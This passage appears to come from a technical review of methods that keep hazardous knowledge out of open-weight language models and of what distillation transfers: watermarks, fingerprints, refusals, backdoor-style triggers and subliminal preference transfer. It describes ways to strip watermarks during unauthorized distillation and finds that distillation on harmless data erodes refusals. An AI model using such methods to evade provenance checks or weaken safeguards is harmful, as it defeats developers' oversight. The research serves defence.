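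At the largest model size, DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone. It also harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary biology less than RMU did, though more than filtering alone. On medical exam questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these fine-tuning budgets are small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

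These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical papers well enough, and part of that improvement comes from learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the model can answer specialist questions. The number of tokens a filter withstands therefore means little unless the test for success is also stated.

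### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All filters depend on labels, and labelling a huge body of text accurately is expensive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers still don't know which training content leads to which abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates some hazardous documents being missed in labelling. The model trains on the hazardous text, but the method steers what it learns from that text into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

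Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves some attention heads and some feed-forward units for the hazardous subject. How the model trains on each text then depends on that text's label.

| Label | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Safe | All except the reserved weights | Ordinary weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on safe text teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them does little harm. The method handles uncertain texts better than filtering does. An unlabeled hazardous document could change any weight, but Shilov and colleagues found that it mostly changes the reserved ones, which already deal with the subject.

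They tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. When they filtered the data, the model still learned Spanish quickly if even a few Spanish stories got through. With SGTM, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the share of unlabelled stories grew. Less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights of larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

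In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. For the same loss of other knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. To bring the knowledge back, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology after either SGTM or the stricter filter, 85 million after the weaker filter and 13 million after RMU. SGTM is thus about as durable as good filtering but copes better with bad labels. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer can also keep the complete model for trusted users and release only the reduced one.

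SGTM must be used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a version called REX for already trained models. It applies to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. REX adds new experts, lets hazardous text update only those, and removes them before release. The original experts continue to train on general text, and according to the paper, their hazardous knowledge should fade because nothing reinforces it.

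That expectation needs a careful test, because hazardous knowledge in the original experts could survive training on general text, as secret triggers often do. Deeb and Roger's procedure, which tests for facts absent from the attack data, could reveal any knowledge that survived.

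## What distillation passes on

Filtering and removable experts both limit which weights hazardous text can affect. A developer can also distil an unlearned model into a new one, which could get the hazardous knowledge only through the old model's outputs. When someone distils an open model, its watermarks, fingerprints and refusals can likewise reach the new model only through the old model's outputs.

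### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an ideal case. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then used the English-only model as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a new network with random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on English and Korean text until almost no difference remained.

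The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten step sizes and at each point kept the result that was best for the attacker. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the teacher. The same happened with arithmetic, where the teacher had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

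Many unlearning methods try to make a model produce the same outputs as one that never saw the hazardous text. The bilingual student did this almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly, because matching the teacher had only suppressed what it learned in its earlier training.

### Unlearning before distillation

A developer who had a capable model without the hazardous knowledge could just release it, so Lee and colleagues replaced this ideal teacher with an unlearned model. Their method, *Unlearn-and-Distill*, applies ordinary unlearning to a model and then trains a randomly initialized student to match the unlearned model.

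The unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and one that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uniform as possible. The last raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4, about what it would get by treating every token as equally likely, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation used unlabelled text.

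The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the student inherited the faults of a poor teacher. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the uniform-prediction teacher.

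The main drawback is the compute required, since the student takes as many training steps as the original model did. Some developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them unlearning the teacher first adds little compute.

### Resetting part of the student

Lee and colleagues also looked for a cheaper version. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation from the undamaged one. The student starts from

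$$\theta_{\mathrm{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the student is an entirely new network.

Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair longer. In the language test, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That figure counts training steps and leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher at each distillation step.

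The test on WMDP was less favourable. The researchers used Google's finished Gemma-2-2B model and had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used in its original training. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and added no noise. UNDO made both biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn than unlearning alone did, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability.

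More heavily damaged models did not fully recover on that budget. With $\alpha = 0.35$, MMLU accuracy recovered to only 37%, compared with 55% for the original model, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ it stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues expect large developers to do better because they have the original training data and more compute. Nobody has shown this on a model of that size or larger, so the 60–80% figure applies only to models with 100 to 300 million parameters.

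### Watermarks in the student's text

A text watermark is part of the teacher's ordinary output, so a student trained on that output tends to learn the watermark too. Sander and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 and called it *radioactivity*. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence of radioactivity, with p-values below $10^{-30}$, even under the strictest conditions, when the teacher's weights are private and the owner does not know which texts the student trained on.

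Pan and colleagues measured how much the watermark's complexity matters. Their teacher model generated 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama on them. They tested a green-list watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. Both favour certain tokens depending on the preceding ones. The table gives the median p-value for a million tokens of the student model's output.

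| Preceding tokens that set the rule | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6\times10^{-25979}$ | $6\times10^{-4028}$ |
| 1 | $5\times10^{-2537}$ | $6\times10^{-887}$ |
| 2 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

As in Xue and colleagues' tests, longer contexts made the rule harder to learn. The student learns the rule well only for contexts common in its training text, and many of the longer contexts it generates never appeared there. An owner can therefore choose a rule too complex for a student to learn, but then loses the evidence that the student was distilled from the owner's model.

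Pan and colleagues also tested whether someone could distil the teacher without passing on the watermark. Paraphrasing the training text with an ordinary tool removed weak signals but not strong ones. When the green list depended on one preceding token, its p-value over 30,000 tokens of student text was still $10^{-7}$ after paraphrasing. Two methods that first estimate the watermark's rule raised the p-value above 0.01 in every test. One rewrites the training text, and the other counteracts the signal as the student generates text. The second method also left the student about as capable as one trained without any removal.

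That method may not remove the watermark completely. For the simplest green list, the p-value fell from 0.08 with 1,000 tokens to 0.012 with 3,000, so an owner with more text might still detect the watermark. The correction is also in the code that samples tokens, so the watermark would reappear if someone published the student's weights. The owner's basic problem remains that an attacker may be able to estimate a rule that is simple enough for a student to learn.

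### Marks that ordinary outputs do not carry

A fingerprint in the weights or in secret trigger responses is much less likely to reach a student. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* that the student copies none of the teacher's weights and ordinary training inputs contain no triggers, so training does not teach it either mark. This explanation fits Ngo and colleagues' finding that a copy of a watermarked image classifier, trained only on the original's answers, did not regain the trigger responses.

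Karim and colleagues designed TwinMark to put a watermark where a student model will copy it. The method is for image models whose users can see either the score for each class or the *features*, the internal description of the image from which the model computes the scores. The owner turns a secret key into a string of bits and writes the bits into both. They form a small pattern in the scores that differs from class to class, and they set the signs of certain averages of the features over a fixed collection of images.

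Ten teachers were trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, and each was distilled in two ways. In students that imitated the features, 3% of the feature bits were wrong, as were 50% of the score bits, which is chance level. In students that imitated the scores, 11% of the score bits and 50% of the feature bits were wrong. The matching mark was detectable in all of these students and in 39 of 40 students with other architectures. Marking lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.3 points.

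An inherited mark can still be removed. Four of five removal methods, including further training, erased the score mark from the students, although accuracy fell by 12 to 19 points. The feature mark survived all five, but rotating a teacher's features hid it without reducing accuracy. TwinMark also requires a student that imitates complete scores or features, and a language model distilled from text alone receives neither.

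### Refusals in distilled models

Refusals are ordinary outputs, so a student can learn them through distillation, but the teacher refuses only certain requests. If the training prompts are all harmless, the student sees no refusals to learn from. Distillation then amounts to fine-tuning on harmless data, which can also weaken refusals the student already has.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, in several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students that already refused harmful requests more useful but also more willing to comply with such requests. The fixed text placed around each request during training weakened refusals further. The experiments used only LoRA. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for medical models trained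 on a teacher's safe answers, none of which were refusals. *DART* (2026) hypothesizes that students acquire a teacher's explicit knowledge of a task but lose the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

Much of the other evidence concerns students of DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, on Chinese-language tests, the students were 2.17% less accurate at recognising risky content than the models they started from. That change is small, and recognising risky content is a different task from refusing to produce it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average failure rate of 50.24% across four tests. Three of the tests counted harmful answers as failures, and the fourth counted refusals of harmless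 requests.

Adding harmful requests to the training data does not always make a student model safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on safe responses by DeepSeek-R1, but the students still gave harmful answers. The paper attributes this to the reasoning before the responses, some of which did not identify the request as harmful and some of which wavered before reaching a safe answer. A student trained on the whole text learns to waver as well as to refuse, and may then give a harmful answer.

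Students can also inherit the way a teacher arrives at a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied two students of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. For some requests, the first sentence of the reasoning determined whether the model refused. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is not a student of R1, the outcome was settled more gradually. The two students had different starting weights, so the pattern they share most likely came from the teacher's text.

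A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's excesses. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher's internal state so strongly that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet its student became safer without refusing harmless requests. So refusals seem to pass on only if the training prompts call for them, and even then the student may learn something different from what the developer wanted.

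### A preference passed on through numbers

All of these results concern properties that are either visible in the teacher's outputs or absent from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more troubling case, which they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but doesn't receive the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

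The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When given the same opening instruction as in training, the trained model named the wolf in up to 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that instruction, it did so in 13%. The effect was absent with full fine-tuning, so they attributed it to LoRA.

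Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal state in a roughly constant direction. This changes its answers about animals and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training the student on those numbers shifts its state in nearly the same direction, because that makes the numbers easier to predict, so the student acquires the preference too. For four animals, adding the direction to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

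### The argument from one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer should occur when teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if we consider a single training step and measure the difference in outputs by its square. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take a small step $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trait}}(\theta_0)$ that strengthens a trait. For an unrelated input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. One step of training to imitate those outputs moves the student by

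$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T,$$

which changes its loss on the trait by about

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trait}}\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The right side cannot be positive, so imitating the teacher on inputs about any subject moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its preference for cats is $\theta_1$, it outputs the number $0.6\theta_1 + 0.8\theta_2$, and both weights start at zero. Raising the teacher's $\theta_1$ to 1 raises its output to 0.6. A student that starts as the same model and is trained only to output 0.6 moves along the gradient to $(0.36, 0.48)$, so it gains more than a third of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student were a different model whose output is $-0.6\theta_1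 + 0.8\theta_2$, the same training would move it to $(-0.36, 0.48)$ and lower its preference for cats.

The formula also covers a secret trigger whose unit stays off for ordinary inputs. For those inputs, $J(x)\Delta_T = 0$, so a student trained on them learns nothing about the trigger, even if it shares the teacher's starting weights.

A proof about one training step may not hold over thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

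The gradients for imitation and for digit recognition were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they were slightly aligned at 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before but its digit accuracy fell to 10%, so this very weak alignment accounted for the whole effect.

### Students that share less with the teacher

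These findings suggest that a student gets what the teacher's outputs express on the training inputs, and possibly more if it starts from the teacher's weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student have to share. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models, and had teachers pass on preferences for animals to students through numbers. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control student and, among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal. "Data" means the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and its content for OLMo.

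| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

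Chance would rarely put more than about 6% of students above all the controls. Preferences therefore pass between different models too, which contradicts the common view that teacher and student must share an initialization. They also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But the effect was much larger within the same model. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. Transfer does not require LoRA, since it also occurred in Pythia with full fine-tuning.

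Part of the explanation is that the numbers contain patterns a reader would not notice. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore a statistical bias in the output, like a very simple watermark. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that connect a preference to such a bias. Similar pretraining might produce some of those structures in separate models, which would explain the weak transfer between them.

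When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, sharing a starting model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the training text did not mention bears. The preference was still present in the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher gave animal words more weight as possible next tokens. In a related test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left animal names out of the comparison. Most of that transfer therefore came through the probabilities of animal names, which a filter on the text doesn't reach.

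In TwinMark's main test, all the students started from their teachers' initial weights, yet they did not pick up the mark they weren't trained to imitate. This is only weak evidence against the second half of the rule, because the setup made both marks hard to pick up. The teacher adds the score mark after its ordinary computation, so its trained weights contain little of that mark. Students that imitated the scores kept an untrained version of the layer from which the owner reads the feature mark.

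The first half of the rule holds up well if "outputs" includes probabilities and statistical traces as well as what the text says. The second half is right about the size of the effect but makes the distinction too absolute. The rule also leaves out what the student had before distillation, such as the bilingual model's Korean or an aligned student's refusals.

### Old knowledge in a partly reset student

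UNDO's student starts from weakened copies of the teacher's weights. Some hazardous knowledge may remain in those weights, and imitating the teacher may rebuild more. Let $d$ be the gap between the teacher's weights and the student's. When $d$ is small, the student's first step is about $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,d$. By the same calculation as before, this step never points away from the teacher, whose weights still hold the suppressed knowledge. A larger $\alpha$ resets the weights further and makes this approximation less accurate, so it should weaken both effects.

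Resistance rises with larger $\alpha$, which fits this account, but it would also rise if leftover weights were the only problem. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give two students the same damaged weights, then distil one from the unlearned model and the other from a model trained on filtered data. If the first student relearned the removed knowledge faster, the unlearned teacher's outputs would have helped to rebuild it.

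The WMDP test is the most exposed to both routes. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, every weight kept its sign and three quarters of its size. A student with new random weights keeps nothing of the teacher's weights, and Lee and colleagues' best such students relearned about as slowly as filtered models, so the teacher's outputs can have passed on little. Tang and colleagues' transfer between unrelated models is consistent with this because a preference for one animal is far less to pass on than a language. A developer able to do a full reset should still draw new random weights rather than reuse the teacher's initial weights.
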